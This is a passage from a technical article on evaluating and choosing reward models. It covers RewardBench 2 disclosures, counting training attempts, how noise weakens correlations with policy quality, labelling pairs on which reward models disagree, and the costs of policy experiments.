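| Domain scores | Factuality 74 (70–78), instruction following 44 (37–52), Math 62 (54–68), Safety 90 (86–92), Focus 91 (88–93), Ties 76 (67–84) |
| Attempts | 120 reward models in the whole project; developer to supply the number for this base model |
| Selection | Best RewardBench 2 score among runs with different settings and seeds |
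| Repeat run | 71.9 with the same settings; developer to supply a third run |
| Contamination | Developer to supply the overlap between training data and test prompts, and the score without matching prompts |
| Best of 16 from Tulu 3 8B SFT | 56.4 (55.7 for the repeat run), average of seven tests |
| PPO from Tulu 3 8B SFT | 54.5 (55.8 for the repeat run), average of nine tests; starting policy 54.1; different lineage |

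The rank interval and tier assume a correlation of 0.5 between models. An operator with per-prompt results could use the real correlations instead. The interval for Ties treats its score as a proportion. The last row is most useful to someone planning to train a Tulu model, since it shows that this reward model barely improved one.

### What developers should disclose

A useful count of attempts includes every candidate whose score could have influenced the choice, whether it differed in checkpoint, seed, training settings, data mixture or, for generative judges, prompt. The International Network asks evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, and to tune on separate data from that used for the final results. It calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes".

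As a starting point, the network suggests exploring on two to five items, tuning on 70–80% of the data and reporting results on the remaining 20–30%. That split would be a poor choice for RewardBench 2 because it would leave only 32 to 48 instruction-following prompts for the final result, with a standard error of 7 to 8 points for a model that scores 66%. Developers should instead tune on other data and keep the whole benchmark for the final test. The network's guidance allows for this, since the network describes the percentages as only a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of each set usually matters more.

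Developers also have a reason not to disclose their number of attempts, because one who admits to 100 looks worse than one who gives no number. The leaderboard can reduce this disadvantage by printing "not disclosed" in the empty field, but it can verify the number of attempts only for its own hidden set.

Three training runs are too few to measure how much one recipe's scores vary, because the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. But if 20 developers each publish three runs and the spread is similar across recipes, the pooled estimate is accurate to within about 30%. That is a good reason to publish every score, not just the average. A claim about a training method should use the average, but a leaderboard row should show the score of the checkpoint that people can download.

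### Claims that a benchmark predicts better policies

Preregistration means writing down the experiments and the analysis before seeing the results. This matters because the choice of metric alone can change the conclusion. *Personalized RewardBench* reports four measures of agreement between its ranking of six reward models and the quality of their PPO policies, with values of 0.93, 0.57, 0.48 and 0.37, without intervals. The measures have different scales, so the highest value doesn't indicate the strongest evidence. A researcher who picked a measure after seeing the values could describe the result as excellent or weak.

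Repeated training runs matter because noise in the policies' scores hides real relationships. Let τ be the standard deviation of true policy quality across reward models, σ the standard deviation between runs with the same reward model, and m the number of runs for each. Then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(τ²/(τ² + σ²/m))

If τ and σ are equal, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as about 0.57 with one run per reward model and 0.72 with four. In Ai2's PPO experiment, for example, single runs could have hidden real differences among the nine matched reward models.

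### How to choose a reward model

A user can treat the top tier as a shortlist, preferably after recalculating the scores with weights that suit the intended use. For PPO, the list should also include a reward model from the policy's own lineage, even if it ranks lower. Malik and colleagues' advice to reuse the top model's recipe is one way to get one. The remaining steps go from cheap to expensive:

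1. Sample several responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the policy, and score them with every reward model on the shortlist. Check how much the scores vary within each prompt, and read the responses that get the highest scores.
2. Have people label some of the response pairs on which the reward models disagree.
3. Run best-of-N with the remaining candidates, and compare the selected responses using people or a judge unrelated to the reward models. Someone who needs a reward model only for selection can stop here.
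4. Train short PPO runs with the best two or three, using at least two seeds each. Continue the most promising run for longer, since short runs can miss overoptimisation.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why the first step is worthwhile. An 8B judge had strong accuracy on a fixed test set, but late in training it gave almost the same reward to all four responses in each of eight sampled groups. GRPO learns from reward differences within a group, so the policy could learn almost nothing from those scores. A 1.7B judge's rewards varied more, and it trained the best policy in the comparison. Eight groups are a very small sample, but the check takes only minutes to repeat. The paper recommends choosing judges by the quality of the trained policy, not by fixed-set accuracy alone.

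### Spending labels where reward models disagree

If two reward models prefer the same response, a label for that pair can't show which model is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore label only the pairs on which two models disagree most. To measure disagreement, they rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. If model A prefers the first response by 0.6 and model B prefers the second by 0.3, the disagreement is 0.9.

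They compared ten reward models on 1,000 prompts, with five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they took the ten response pairs on which the two models disagreed most and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which response was better. They then ranked the reward models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the wins. This took 450 labels, compared with 10,000 for labelling every pair of responses. The ranking stayed nearly the same over five repetitions with new prompts and responses. Rankings were much less stable when the same number of pairs was chosen at random.

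The ranking was very different from RewardBench 2's. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranks first on RewardBench 2, came last. Seven of the ten models are also among the 21 leaders on RewardBench 2, and the rank correlation between the two lists for those seven is −0.32.

This result doesn't show that the Skywork model is bad in general. It agreed with the judge on 25% of its disputed pairs, but the ten models average only 50% because the judge usually agrees with just one side of a dispute. The method also counts only the most extreme disputes, which may differ from ordinary ones. Some disputes could also be matters of taste. In one published case, the judge preferred the fuller of two reasonable answers about lemmings, while a Skywork model preferred the shorter one. The results don't depend on the judge, Claude, alone, since three researchers labelled 200 of the pairs and their majority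 vote agreed with Claude 94.5% of the time.

Luo and colleagues didn't train policies with the ten reward models. The model they rank first, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, was one of the four that failed to improve a policy in Frick and colleagues' DPO experiment. Luo and colleagues also note that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models, and that their prompts cover specialised fields poorly. The method therefore seems more useful for finding failures, or for choosing between a few finalists, than for running a public leaderboard.

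For finalists, a small change gives an unbiased estimate. Instead of the largest disagreements, the user labels a random sample of all disagreements on the policy's own responses. If the two models disagree on a share d of response pairs, and A is right in a share w of those disputes, then

accuracy of A − accuracy of B = d(2w − 1)

Estimating d, the share of pairs on which the two models disagree, requires no labels. Suppose models A and B disagree on 10% of 2,000 pairs, each from a different prompt. The user labels 100 of those 200 pairs and finds that A is right on 60. A's estimated accuracy is then 2 percentage points higher than B's, with a standard error of 1 point. Labelling pairs chosen at random from all 2,000 would take about 1,000 labels to reach the same precision.

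### Costs and wide intervals

Publishing per-prompt results and intervals takes almost no effort, so operators have little excuse for leaving them out. Developers can easily count attempts if they start early. Requiring three training runs roughly triples the cost of training, which could exclude small teams, so a leaderboard should accept single runs and label them.

Policy experiments are the most expensive item. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that the test of PPE used 128,000 model responses and 12,190 votes. The votes covered 12 models (nine trained policies and three unmodified Llama models), or about 1,016 votes per model. A test needs 29 reward models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. With the same three unmodified models included, that would take about 32,500 votes at the same rate. It makes sense to run such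 a test once for each version of a benchmark, but not for every new entry.

The International Network does not say what evaluators with little money should do first. A sensible order is to publish existing data, record the attempts, repeat training runs and finally build a hidden test set.

Hiding a wide interval doesn't make the order more certain, though showing it may please neither developers, who want a win they can announce, nor users, who get little help from a rank of "8–21". Operators can make the results more useful by letting readers see the paired difference between any two models, or by listing the models that are clearly worse than the leader. They can also narrow the intervals by adding prompts to the three smallest domains. Some developers may prefer a rival leaderboard that prints exact ranks, but companies still compete for first place on Chatbot Arena, which shows rank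 ranges.
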